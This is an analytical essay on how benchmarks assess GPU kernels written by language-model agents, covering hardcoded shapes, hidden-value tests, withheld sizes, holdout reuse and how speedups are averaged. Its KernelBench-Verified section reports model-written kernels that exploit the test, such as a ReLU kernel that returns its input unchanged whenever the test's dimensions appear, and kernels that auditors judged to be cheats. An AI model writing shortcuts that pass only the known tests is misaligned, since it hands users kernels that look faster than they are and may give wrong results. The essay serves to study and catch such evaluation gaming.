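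Agents that started from a working kernel rarely broke it. Younesian and colleagues suggest that the existing code gave agents fewer chances to make assumptions about shape, and that Triton's division of work into blocks encourages general code. They attribute the lower figures for PyTorch-to-HIP to agents hard-coding dimensions in kernels written from scratch, and report correctness drops of up to 40%.

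That 40% seems to come mostly from kernels that did not compile, rather than from over-specialisation. It is the regression rate for Cursor Agent with GPT-5.4, which had 8 to 11 regressions among the 24 tasks in each run. According to the paper's appendix, about seven of the 24 kernels in each run did not compile in the original test either, typically because the code connecting the kernel to Python was missing or malformed. The regressions and passes add up to all 24 tasks, so the regressions must include these kernels. Over three runs, 43 of 72 kernels passed, or 59.7%. Without the roughly 21 that did not compile, the pass rate would be 43 of 51, or about 84%.

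Younesian and colleagues notice that the models with more compilation failures also had more regressions, and infer that these models are more likely to hardcode shapes. But counting the same broken kernels in both figures would produce this pattern even if the models hardcoded shapes equally often. If only kernels that had passed on the seen shapes were counted, hardcoding would still be a real problem, but a smaller one. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, whose kernels compiled at least 95% of the time, had a conditional correctness of 90.3%.

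### How a dimension gets hardcoded

The appendix describes four failures on unseen shapes:

| Task | Speedup on seen shapes | Failure on an unseen shape |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer (PyTorch-to-HIP) | 9.6 | Stops with an error: 64 rows, but the limit is 32 |
| Distillation loss (HIP-to-HIP) | 28.9 | Stops with an error: 37 channels, but the limit is 32 |
| Counting tokens per expert (Triton) | Not given | Stops with an error: a size must be a power of two |
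| Recurrent attention (Triton) | Not given | Returns numbers that are off by up to 4.70 |

In the first two cases, the agent reserved a fixed amount of fast on-chip memory, just enough for the shapes in the test file. Fixed sizes can make code faster because the compiler can plan memory use in advance and remove loop overhead. The distillation-loss kernel also shows that an agent can add such a limit while improving existing code.

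The last failure is the most dangerous in practice because the kernel returns wrong numbers without raising an error. If it raised one, the program could catch it and run the original code instead.

Some fixed numbers in a kernel are values the model uses by default, rather than values chosen to fit the test shapes. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), language models wrote CUDA kernels for ten input sizes, with the size stated in the prompt. Three block-size settings accounted for up to 78% of the matrix-multiplication kernels, regardless of the size requested. The kernels were about equally likely to be correct at every size. The models specialised too little, which may make the kernels slower but does not make them incorrect.

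### Why the speedup can rise on unseen shapes

The speedup of the HIP-to-HIP kernels written by Cursor Agent with Opus 4.7 was 23% higher on unseen input shapes than on the shapes the agent had seen. The agent cannot have optimised for the unseen shapes, so they must have left more room for improvement.

For example, suppose starting any kernel takes 10 microseconds, and an agent has halved the time spent on the calculation itself.

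| Input | Original | Agent's kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (seen) | 10 + 10 = 20 µs | 10 + 5 = 15 µs | 1.33 |
| Large (unseen) | 10 + 90 = 100 µs | 10 + 45 = 55 µs | 1.82 |

The generalisation gap is −0.36, although the improvement to the calculation is the same in both rows. Speedups from real kernels vary in a similar way, even among seen shapes. Claude Code wrote one kernel for a language-model layer that sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks. The kernel's speedup ranged from 1.55 to 2.40 on the shapes in its own test file, with larger gains on larger inputs.

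A gap near zero therefore does not rule out over-specialisation. If a kernel's block size suits the unseen shapes poorly but those shapes leave more room for improvement, the two effects can cancel out. One could separate them by having an agent optimise a second kernel directly for the unseen shapes and comparing both kernels on those shapes. Hochgraf and Pai's comparison with the best known kernel for each case works on the same principle.

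The gap also omits every kernel that fails. The distillation-loss kernel, with a speedup of 28.9, adds 1.2 to an agent's mean speedup over 24 tasks on the seen shapes. It fails on the unseen shapes, so the comparison leaves it out, even though it would have been the most striking example of a lost gain. The gap can therefore be interpreted only alongside conditional correctness.

### Which unseen shapes to test

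Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, shows how much test results depend on the choice of input shapes. He planted typical language-model mistakes in otherwise correct kernels, then ran them on many generated inputs. One mistake affected softmax, an operation that turns a row of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. A softmax kernel works on blocks of fixed length and has to pad shorter rows with minus infinity, which contributes nothing because its exponential is zero. The faulty kernel padded with zeros instead. If a row of three zeros is placed in a block of four, the padding counts as a fourth number, and each proportion comes out as 1/4 instead of 1/3.

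The softmax kernel passed all ten tests with regular shapes, such as rows of 256 numbers, which need no padding, but failed six out of ten with boundary shapes, such as rows of three. Sarkar repeated the whole experiment on five GPU models and got the same verdict for every kernel. Testing on more GPUs would not have helped to detect faults like these, whereas a single test with a boundary shape could have exposed the softmax bug. Because Sarkar planted the faults himself, the results do not show how common such faults are in real generated code.

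AgentKernelArena's categories include boundary cases and awkward sizes, so its tests should catch this kind of mistake. But Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the configurations, and four of the eight combinations tested used Claude models. Claude models might miss the same cases when writing kernels as when writing tests, which would inflate their scores. The results show no consistent sign of this. Opus 4.7 did best on the HIP-to-HIP tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the Triton ones. Having a second model family propose another set of shapes would be a better check.

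AMD keeps the held-out configurations private so that future models cannot train on them, but publishes the script that generates them. AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026) explains how users can create their own set of shapes with Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. Results from different sets are not strictly comparable, because one set may contain harder shapes than another.

AMD's *AgentKernelArena release notes* (2026) list task faults corrected by July, when the benchmark had grown to 397 tasks. Two operations had been inaccurate on large shapes, and an implementation of the function GELU had computed ReLU instead. All these operations are among the 24 in the paper's HIP and PyTorch tasks. If the faults were present in April, they could have affected a few outcomes, each worth about 4 percentage points in a single run of the 24 tasks. All the tests also ran on one GPU model,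 so they do not cover the differences between GPUs that Wang and colleagues measured.

### Stricter baselines and hidden values

A kernel can also be over-specialised to the numbers in its test arrays. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write kernels for the KernelBench problems, then changed two parts of the usual evaluation. For the strongest model, GPT-5.5, the geometric mean speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88.

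Zhang and colleagues first changed the baseline by turning on a PyTorch setting that allows it to use TF32, a slightly less precise number format in which recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply matrices much faster. KernelBench had left this setting off, so a kernel could appear fast simply by using TF32. The resulting drop in measured speedup is not a sign of over-specialisation, because only the baseline changed.

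The second change tests directly for over-specialisation. KernelBench normally fills its arrays with random numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues also multiplied these numbers by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and rejected any kernel that gave a wrong answer on any version. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, but GPT-5.5 had written a ReLU kernel that returned the array unchanged if its dimensions exactly matched the test's. This is correct when every number is positive, and it gave a speedup of 374, but the kernel failed the test with negative numbers.

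Other failures were ordinary numerical mistakes. One kernel calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. Its error stayed below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

The two changes affected different problems. Zhang and colleagues count a problem as affected by the baseline if at least one model's speedup on it fell by half or more, and as affected by the hidden tests if at least one model's kernel passed the standard test but failed a hidden one.

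| Problems | Baseline only | Hidden tests only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations (100) | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
| Combined operations (100) | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| Whole networks (50) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| All (250) | 21.2% | 11.6% | 2.4% | 64.8% |

These percentages pool seven models, so GPT-5.5 alone failed on fewer than 11.6% of the problems. They also don't measure how much each change lowered its speedup. On combined operations, the new baseline cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then cut it to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests cut it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then cut it to 0.90. Most of the decline therefore comes from the new baseline, and the rest from kernels that depended on the test values.

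The hidden tests do not catch everything. One model's kernel for a loss function matched predictions with the wrong targets, but it passed because the function averages about a billion random terms and the average barely changed. Two language models audited the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch and agreed that six were suspicious. Zhang and colleagues judged four of the six to be cheats.

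### When a fixed shape is legitimate

Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the input shapes the same in their hidden tests. They argue that specialising for a shape is a normal way to make kernels fast, and that testing other shapes would penalise it. Their example is a kernel with a loop fixed at 64 channels, which ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch because the compiler could plan the whole loop in advance. Younesian and colleagues treat this kind of reliance on a fixed shape as a failure to generalise.

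Which view is right depends on the dimension. The number of channels in a neural network is usually fixed at design time, so a kernel limited to 64 channels can work for that network indefinitely. The number of rows often depends on users' requests, so the feed-forward kernel's limit of 32 rows could cause failures when demand is high. AgentKernelArena's prompts could resolve this by specifying which dimensions may vary and over what range. The example in the paper calls for maximum speed and correct output but gives no such range.

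Tests of shapes and tests of values also catch different faults. New values would not reveal the 32-row limit, and a new shape would not make the ReLU shortcut give a wrong answer, because it calls a correct kernel on any other shape. AgentKernelArena would record a pass, and only the sharp drop in speedup from 374 would reveal the shortcut.

### Checking extra shapes during the search

More recent work at Amazon tests kernels on extra shapes while the search is still running. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 to write kernels for 235 Nvidia benchmark problems, which have an average of 17 visible input shapes each. When a kernel became the fastest so far for its problem, the system usually tested it again on extreme input values and on other shapes, some larger than any in the benchmark. Of the kernels it checked, 95.9% passed, 1.8% failed,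 and the rest received neither verdict.

One failure involved part of an image-processing network. The fastest early kernel, with a speedup of 5.73, did some arithmetic at low precision. It passed on all the official shapes but failed on some of the extra ones because the rounding errors grew with the number of terms in each sum. Fixing this reduced the speedup to 4.17. The search continued from the corrected kernel and reached a speedup of 15.20, so requiring correct answers for other shapes did not prevent a much faster solution.

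The high pass rate is not directly comparable with AgentKernelArena's results, because the model is newer and a kernel that has to work on 17 visible shapes has less scope for hardcoding than one tested on five. The search was also told when its best kernel failed the extra checks, so the later kernels were not tested on entirely unseen targets. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), where the searches also received repeated feedback, 16 of 53 speed gains did not carry over to a withheld configuration.

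## GPU programs scored on a size withheld from the search

In Amazon's system, the search received the results of the extra checks. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) instead withholds one problem size per task from the search and measures performance on it once, after the search ends.

### The search loop

Metal-Sci has ten scientific computing tasks, such as simulating heat, gravity and fluid flow, that use Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. Each task comes with a working kernel to start from, a reference program for checking answers, three sizes used in the search and one withheld from it. The language models Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each ran one search per task on an Apple M1 Pro chip.

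In every round, the model receives its previous kernel, the best kernel so far, and a report of compiler errors, wrong answers and speeds on the seen sizes. It then writes a new kernel. The loop keeps this kernel only if it gives correct answers on all three seen sizes and its combined score beats the current best. Eight of the ten tasks had 10 rounds, and the other two had 15 and 25.

### The roofline

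The roofline is an upper limit on a kernel's speed, calculated from the hardware's specifications:

maximum speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The M1 Pro can perform 4,500 billion operations per second, and its main memory delivers 200 GB per second. A kernel therefore needs at least 22.5 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. In the heat simulation, updating one grid cell takes about seven operations and moves 8 bytes. Memory limits the kernel to 25 billion cells per second, which uses less than 4% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. A kernel that updates 20 billion cells per second would reach 80% of that limit and score 0.8 on this task.

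Unlike a speedup, a fraction of the limit shows how much room for improvement remains. In a simulation of sound waves, Opus 4.7's kernel was 1.26 times as fast as the starting kernel on the seen sizes but no faster on the withheld one. Both kernels ran at about 97% of the limit on the withheld size, so Opus 4.7's could not have been much faster there.

The limit does not affect which kernel the loop keeps, because every kernel's speed on a given size is divided by the same limit. It also cancels out when Gallego divides the final kernel's score by the starting kernel's to get a speedup.

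The calculated limits are approximate because they ignore the cache. One fluid-flow kernel reached 122% of its limit on a grid small enough to fit in the cache. A low fraction of the limit can also be misleading. The gravity kernels reached only about 2% of peak arithmetic speed at the withheld size, probably because 512 bodies give the chip too little work in parallel.

### Which gains carried over

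In 21 of the 30 searches, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the seen sizes. In 14 of these, it was also at least 5% faster on the withheld size. The table gives the speedups for the six tasks with the largest gains, first on the seen sizes and then on the withheld one.

| Task | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma equilibrium | 1.89 → 2.05 | 2.89 → 2.91 | 1.93 → 1.86 |
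| Molecular dynamics | 1.77 → 1.24 | 1.98 → 1.87 | 1.62 → 1.34 |
| Gravity | 2.83 → 1.24 | 2.00 → 1.50 | 2.19 → 1.37 |
| Fluid flow | 1.46 → 0.97 | 1.06 → 1.16 | 1.33 → 1.01 |
| Fourier transform | 1.03 → 1.12 | 1.19 → 1.20 | 2.95 → 0.23 |
| Random sampling | 10.6 → wrong | 10.7 → 17.6 | 7.19 → 18.6 |

The plasma task shows why some gains carry over almost completely. Each step has to find the largest value on a grid. Opus 4.7 and Gemini both had groups of threads compare values in pairs, then compare the larger value from each pair, which helps on a grid of any size. Gemini also read four numbers from memory at a time.

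The heat task gives a rough idea of the measurement error. Neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 found anything better than the starting kernel, so both searches returned it unchanged. At the withheld size, these identical copies measured 14% and 18% slower than the original. If other tasks are as noisy, differences under about 20% could be measurement error. Eleven of the 14 gains that carried over are larger than that. Of the seven that did not carry over, only the Fourier transform and sampling kernels were clearly slower than the starting kernel. The other five measured 0.88 to 1.01 times its speed.

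*Gaming Without an Attacker* reports 53 gains across Metal-Sci and a second suite of cryptographic tasks, 16 of which did not carry over to the withheld size. It attributes two of those 16 failures to a lack of room for improvement at that size rather than to overfitting.

### A Fourier transform with three fast sizes

A Fourier transform breaks data down into waves of different frequencies. For a cube with N points along each side, the program transforms every line of N points in each of the three directions. Each output is a sum of N terms if calculated directly. The fast Fourier transform shares partial results between outputs and finishes a line in log₂ N stages. A line of 256 points takes 8 stages instead of 256 terms per output, or about a thirty-second of the arithmetic.

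GPT-5.5's kernel had separate fast routines for lines of 32, 64 and 128 points, the three seen sizes, and used the direct sum for any other length. Compared with the starting kernel, which uses a fast transform for every length, it ran at 2.95 times the speed on the seen sizes and 0.23 times the speed on the withheld 256³ cube.

The three passes move 96 bytes per point, so the roofline gives a running time of at least 8 milliseconds for the cube at 200 GB per second.

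| Kernel on the 256³ cube | Share of the limit | Implied time |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest possible | 100% | 8 ms |
| Starting kernel | 37% | 22 ms |
| GPT-5.5's kernel | 8.5% | 95 ms |

The kernel does 32 times as much arithmetic as the starting kernel but takes only about four times as long, presumably because the starting kernel spends most of its time moving data. Its answers are still correct, so a correctness test alone would have passed it.

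GPT-5.5's fast routines used a general technique in which threads in a group of 32 exchange numbers directly instead of through shared memory. Gemini's kernel applied the same technique to lines of any length, and its smaller gain of 1.19 carried over in full to the withheld size. If GPT-5.5 had kept the starting kernel's code for lengths other than the three its fast routines handled, it would have lost almost nothing at 256.

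### A sampler with the wrong dimension

The sampling task uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples from a probability distribution with d variables. The search used d values of 8, 16 and 32, and the withheld value was 24.

Opus 4.7 made its largest improvement by compiling a separate version of the code for each dimension used in the search. In one round, this raised the speed at d = 8 from 121 to 970 billion operations per second. But the kernel used the d = 32 version whenever d was neither 8 nor 16, so at d = 24 it processed 32 entries from data that had only 24. The covariance of its samples, which describes how the variables vary together, was about ten standard deviations from the correct value.

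Gemini's kernel kept general code that reads d at run time. It stayed correct at d = 24 and was 17.6 times as fast as the starting kernel. The paper's main text describes the general code as a fallback alongside specialised versions, but its appendix says the kernel had only general code. If the appendix is right, specialising was unnecessary even for speed, because Gemini's gain on the sizes used in the search was as large as Opus 4.7's.

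GPT-5.5 wrote special versions for d = 8, 16, 24 and 32, plus a general fallback. It apparently included 24 in case that size mattered. The test at d = 24 measured the version written for that dimension, so the fallback's speed at other dimensions, such as d = 20, remains unknown.

### Why a used target is no longer independent

A score on withheld data stops being a fair estimate once it influences the solution. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrate this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), using data that contain no pattern. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. No rule can predict such labels with more than 50% accuracy.

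They then selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them by vote to make each prediction. The vote appeared to be over 63% accurate on the test examples because they had selected hundreds of coincidental correlations that favoured the right answer on those examples.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, study the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit again and again to a public leaderboard. They start from a standard bound for k candidates scored on n test items:

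P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

The bound holds if each item's score lies between 0 and 1, the items are independent random draws from the population of interest, and the candidates were fixed before anyone scored them. With 100 candidates and 1,000 items, there is at least a 95% chance that every candidate's average score is within 6.4 percentage points of its population average.

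A search loop breaks the last assumption because each candidate depends on earlier results. To restore the guarantee, k has to count every candidate that the loop could have produced under any sequence of results. Suppose each round reveals only whether the loop accepted the candidate. The second candidate then has two possible versions, the third has four, and so on. Over 100 rounds, this adds up to about 10³⁰ possible candidates. These are the error margins for 1,000 items:

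| What the search learns about its 100 candidates | Candidates to count | Error margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 100 | 6.4 points |
| Whether each was accepted, with at most five acceptances | 1.3 billion | 11.1 points |
| Whether each was accepted, with no limit | About 10³⁰ | 19.1 points |

The middle row shows the idea behind Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Most submissions then reveal very little about the test data, much less than if every score were published precisely. Blum and Hardt describe an attack in which an entrant submits random guesses and combines those that scored better than chance. The resulting error grows with √(k/n), so quadrupling the number of submissions, k, doubles the error.

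These are worst cases. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real photo-rating competition with 1,785 scored submissions, even though the leaderboard published precise scores.

The bound cannot give an error margin for Metal-Sci, whose sizes are few and chosen by hand. It also covers only chance differences between a sample and its population, whereas the Fourier transform kernel failed because 256 lay outside the range it was built for. The reason for withholding a size still applies. If an engineer saw the poor result at 256³ and asked GPT-5.5 to add a fast routine for that length, the new kernel would probably do well there, but the result would no longer show how it handles unfamiliar lengths. The engineer would need to test another length, such as 512.

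Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, for reusing test data safely. It returns only a candidate's training score unless the test score differs from it by more than a threshold, in which case it returns the test score with random noise added. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false gain. The method relies on averaging over many test items, so it would not work with a single withheld size, and developers have to replace that size once they have used it.

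### What one withheld size can establish

Passing at one size is weak evidence that a kernel works at others. If a kernel fails on 10% of the sizes its users need, a test at one randomly chosen size will miss the problem 90% of the time. Testing eight random sizes, the same number as AgentKernelArena's new configurations per task, would detect it 57% of the time, and a 95% chance of detection would require 29 sizes.

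Estimating average performance takes even more sizes. For one kernel and one size, the bound above gives an error margin of 136 points on a 100-point scale, so it provides no information about the average. Guaranteeing a margin of 10 points with 95% confidence would take 185 randomly drawn sizes.

Metal-Sci withheld one size per task, which was enough to catch the two worst kernels. They mishandled every size missing from their lists, so almost any new size would have exposed them. A fault that appears only at odd sizes, for example, could easily have gone unnoticed. In nine of the ten tasks, the withheld size lies between the smallest and largest sizes used in the search, so only the Fourier transform task tests a size outside that range.

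Gallego concludes that Gemini was the most robust of the three models because none of its kernels gave wrong answers or slowed down sharply. This is weak evidence about the models, since there was only one search per task. GPT-5.5 happened to include the withheld dimension in its sampling kernel but omit the withheld length from its Fourier transform, and another run could have done the opposite. The experiment also used only one chip. Gallego suggests next evolving kernels on an M2 Pro and testing them on an M4 Max.

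## How scores from several targets are combined and read

Metal-Sci's search kept a new kernel only if its combined score over three sizes beat the current best. Any comparison across several targets needs a rule for combining their scores, and the choice of rule can change which solution wins. Suppose kernel A has speedups of 4, 1 and 0.5 on three targets, and kernel B has a speedup of 1.5 on each.

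### Six summaries of two kernels

For n speedups s₁ to sₙ, the three common means are

arithmetic = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

geometric = (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

harmonic = n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ)

Researchers also use the minimum score, the share of targets on which a kernel scores above a threshold, and the average rank, which is a kernel's position among the kernels compared, averaged over the targets.

| Summary | Kernel A | Kernel B | Question |
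|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.83 | 1.50 | How much more work gets done if every target is busy for equal time? |
| Geometric mean | 1.26 | 1.50 | By what factor is the kernel typically faster? |
| Harmonic mean | 0.92 | 1.50 | How much faster is a fixed amount of work on every target? |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 1.50 | How bad is the worst target? |
| Share above 1 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | On how many targets does the kernel beat the baseline? |
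| Average rank | 1.67 | 1.33 | How does the kernel usually place among its rivals? |

A scores higher than B only on the arithmetic mean. Whether that is the right mean depends on how the work is divided. Suppose the targets are three GPUs, and the baseline finishes 100 jobs a day on each. If all three GPUs run all day and any job can go to any GPU, A is better because it finishes 400 + 100 + 50 = 550 jobs a day and B finishes 450. If each GPU has its own 100 jobs to finish, A needs 0.25 + 1 + 2 = 3.25 GPU-days, B needs 2 and the baseline needs 3. A is then slower than the baseline, and the harmonic mean correctly gives its overall speedup as 3 / 3.25 = 0.92.

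The geometric mean matches neither total, but changing the baseline cannot change its ranking. Suppose a new PyTorch version doubles the baseline's speed on the first target. A's speedups become 2, 1 and 0.5, and B's become 0.75, 1.5 and 1.5. B now has the higher arithmetic mean, 1.25 to A's 1.17, although neither kernel has changed. The ratio of A's geometric mean to B's stays at 0.84. This is useful for speedups over PyTorch because PyTorch's own speed relative to the hardware's limits varies between GPUs.

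A share depends on its threshold. With a threshold of 2 instead of 1, A leads by one target to none. A share also ignores the size of any loss, which is partly why the packing rule FS2 looked much worse by average excess than by its share of near-wins. Average rank has the further weakness of depending on which other kernels are compared. Suppose two more kernels are added, with speedups of 3 and 2 on the first target but below 0.5 on the others. B drops from second to fourth on the first target, so its average rank worsens to 2, and A now leads with 1.67.

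The choice of summary matters even more when the score guides a search. Suppose the search could raise A's speedup either from 4 to 5 on the first target or from 0.5 to 1.5 on the last. Either change raises the arithmetic mean to 2.17. But if the baseline takes 12 milliseconds on each target, the first change saves 0.6 milliseconds per run and the second saves 16. The harmonic mean reflects this difference, rising to 0.94 after the first change and 1.57 after the second. A search that maximises the arithmetic mean can therefore produce a specialist even when the score includes every target.

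### Total running time

A developer who knows how often each target occurs can skip the means and add up the time:

overall speedup = Σ wᵢbᵢ / Σ wᵢtᵢ

Here wᵢ is the number of runs on target i, bᵢ is the baseline's running time and tᵢ is the kernel's. Suppose the targets are three input shapes and the baseline takes 12 milliseconds on each. Kernel A takes 3, 12 and 24 milliseconds on the three shapes, and kernel B takes 8 on each. If the shapes are equally common, A averages 13 milliseconds per run, so B is better. If 90% of runs use the first shape and 5% use each of the others, A averages 4.5 milliseconds and is 2.67 times as fast as the baseline. If the other two shapes split the remaining runs equally, A beats B once the first shape accounts for more than two-thirds of runs.

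This figure should replace all the means when the usage is known and the goal is to reduce total time. If the targets are GPUs with different rental prices, the weights can include the price per hour. Developers of a public library rarely know how people will use it, so they still need a summary that works without weights. Total time is the wrong measure if every request has a deadline, because A's 24 milliseconds might be too long even if that shape rarely occurs.

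*Comparing and summarizing benchmark performance*, course material from the University of Washington, gives a similar rule, with a weighted arithmetic mean for running times and a weighted harmonic mean for rates. Benchmarks do not always follow it. According to AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* (2026), AgentKernelArena averages the speedups of a task's test cases, but takes the ratio of the aggregate running times if it has no explicit speedups. With three test cases like those above, kernel A would score 1.83 by the first method and 0.92 by the second.

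### The performance portability metric

Supercomputing centres had the same problem before language models wrote kernels, because scientific programs often have to run on machines from several makers. Pennycook, Sewall and Lee (2016), in *A Metric for Performance Portability*, proposed a single score based on efficiency instead of speedup. Efficiency lies between 0 and 1 and can be measured in two ways. Architectural efficiency is the share of the hardware's peak performance the program reaches. Application efficiency compares the program with the fastest known one for the same problem on the same platform, so a program that takes twice as long has an efficiency of 0.5.

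For a stated set of n platforms, the score is

n / (1/e₁ + … + 1/eₙ) if the program works on every platform, and 0 otherwise

where eᵢ is the efficiency on platform i. With application efficiency, the score has a simple meaning. A program that scores 0.5 takes, on average, twice as long as the best known program for each platform.

Pennycook and colleagues illustrate the metric with an invented program that has application efficiencies of 100%, 80%, 50% and 20% on four platforms and is not supported on a fifth.

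| Platforms counted | Score |
|---|---|
| All five | 0% |
| The four that work | 43% |
| The best three | 71% |
| The best one | 100% |

The program is the same in every row, so a score means little without the list of platforms. When measured by architectural efficiency, the program scores only 14% on the four platforms where it works.

A program can have high architectural efficiency even if it keeps the hardware busy with unnecessary work. Application efficiency needs a good competing program for comparison. In Intel's *Working with Application Efficiency*, a guide to its analysis software, a program scores 100% on every platform where it runs when there are no other programs to compare it with. Its score on one platform falls to 20% when a faster program is added to the data. *Towards Portability at Scale* (2025), a study of a water-flow simulation on four supercomputers, uses architectural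 efficiency because no highly optimised version was available for every machine.

The metric also allows different code on different platforms. *A Performance-Portable SYCL Implementation of CRK-HACC for Exascale* (2023), which applies the metric to a cosmology program, notes that specialised code paths carry no penalty. A program with several specialised versions of its code can therefore get a perfect score if it always runs the right one for the platform. The metric does not include the effort of writing and maintaining those versions.

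### Marowka's objections and the replies

In *Toward Open Repository of Performance Portability of Applications, Benchmarks and Models* (2023), Ami Marowka calls the metric's scores unintuitive and unrealistic. Marowka mainly objects to the rule that a program scores zero if any platform in the set doesn't support it. Some platform always fails to support a given program, so researchers who follow the rule get zeros, and many avoid them by dropping the unsupported platforms. Marowka proposes using the arithmetic mean over the supported platforms of one class, such as GPUs.

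The paper compares both means on programs that an earlier study had run on an Intel CPU, an Intel GPU and an Nvidia V100:

| Program | CPU | Intel GPU | V100 | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUD | 36% | 49% | 50% | 44% | 45% |
| SC | 10% | 51% | 93% | 23% | 51% |
| HS | 16% | 96% | 72% | 35% | 62% |
| BP-AW | No result | 82% | 92% | 86% | 87% |

Marowka argues that the arithmetic mean separates the programs better and reflects their efficiencies more faithfully. But it ranks SC above LUD, although SC reaches only 10% on the CPU and LUD never falls below 36%. For someone who needs a program to work reasonably well everywhere, the harmonic mean gives a more useful ranking. BP-AW comes first on both means partly because both leave out its missing CPU result. If the CPU did not support BP-AW, its score under the original zero rule would be 0.

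Sewall, Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Visualizing Performance Portability Metrics*, compared several averages on invented data for ten platforms. One program had an efficiency of 100% on five platforms and 10% on the other five. Another rose in even steps from 10% to 100%. Both had an arithmetic mean and a median of 55%, but the harmonic mean was 18% for the first and 34% for the second. A program that ran on only one platform, at 100%, had an arithmetic mean of 10%, the same as one that ran on every platform at 10%. Sewall and colleagues object to scoring these two equally because failing to run is different from running slowly.

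In *Revisiting a Metric for Performance Portability*, Pennycook and Sewall (2021) answered critics by clarifying their criteria, deriving the metric from first principles and explaining when other metrics fit better. The criteria needed clarifying because the original paper required the score to be directly proportional to the sum of the scores across platforms, which, read literally, describes an arithmetic mean. Marowka responded in *A comparison of two performance portability metrics* that the revised principles hold for architectural efficiency based on throughput but not for application efficiency based on running times. Marowka also argues that the harmonic metric loses information and the arithmetic one does not, but the arithmetic mean can lose information too, since two very different programs in the 2020 data share an arithmetic mean of 55%.

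Both means are also open to the objection that an application efficiency can fall when a faster implementation appears, even if the program runs as before. The ranking can also change. Kernels A and B, compared only with each other, have harmonic scores of 0.55 and 0.64. If a third kernel reaches a speedup of 8 on the first target, A's score drops to 0.46 and B's to 0.41, so A now ranks above B. Intel advises users to record the best known results and recalculate the efficiencies when they change. Marowka (2024) argues that the way researchers now use application efficiency departs from its original definition, and proposes a different measure called portability efficiency.

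Much of the dispute is about who chooses the platforms and when. If developers list the platforms they need before testing, a score of zero correctly shows that the program does not meet the requirement. If they test whatever machines are available, a zero may come from one machine that nobody planned to use. Both sides suggest separate scores for CPUs and GPUs.

### Scores on five supercomputers

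*Taking GPU Programming Models to Task for Performance Portability* (Davis, Sivaraman and colleagues) applied the metric to five small scientific programs on five supercomputers. Three had Nvidia GPUs (V100, A100 and H100) and two had AMD GPUs (MI50 and MI250X). The researchers compared native code, written in CUDA for Nvidia and HIP for AMD, with five ways of writing a single version that runs on both. SYCL extends the C++ language, Kokkos and RAJA are C++ libraries, and OpenMP and OpenACC use annotations in ordinary code. The researchers left settings such as block size at their defaults, so the scores describe largely untuned code.

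| Program | Native | SYCL | Kokkos | RAJA | OpenMP | OpenACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelStream (dot product) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| XSBench | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| CloverLeaf | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0 |
| su3_bench | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| miniBUDE | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

Davis and colleagues conclude that SYCL was the most consistent of the portable options, followed by RAJA and Kokkos. Native code scored below Kokkos on XSBench, probably because the AMD version was a direct translation of the Nvidia code with little further optimisation.

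CloverLeaf's score of zero shows how much the zero rule can matter. The OpenACC compiler for AMD lacked a feature that CloverLeaf needs, so the program ran only on the three Nvidia machines, where it scored 0.98. The zero is irrelevant to a laboratory that owns only Nvidia GPUs.

OpenACC's score of 0.58 on BabelStream is harder to interpret without separate results for each maker's machines. The published running times imply a score of about 0.97 on the Nvidia machines and 0.37 on the AMD ones. OpenMP, which scored 0.49, nearly matched the best version on the V100 but reached only 31% of the best speed on the H100, so its weakness was not limited to one maker.

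### A mean speedup of 22 or 2.7

The choice of mean has an even larger effect on the speedups of kernels written by language models. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4LLM*, used a search system to write kernels for the 100 KernelBench tasks that combine several operations. All the kernels ran on an A100, so these averages cover different tasks rather than different devices. The best settings for two language models gave these results:

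| Speedup over PyTorch | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 22.157 | 28.002 |
| Geometric mean | 2.745 | 2.546 |
| Median | 1.680 | 1.683 |
| Share above 1 | 97% | 99% |
| Share above 2 | 39% | 41% |

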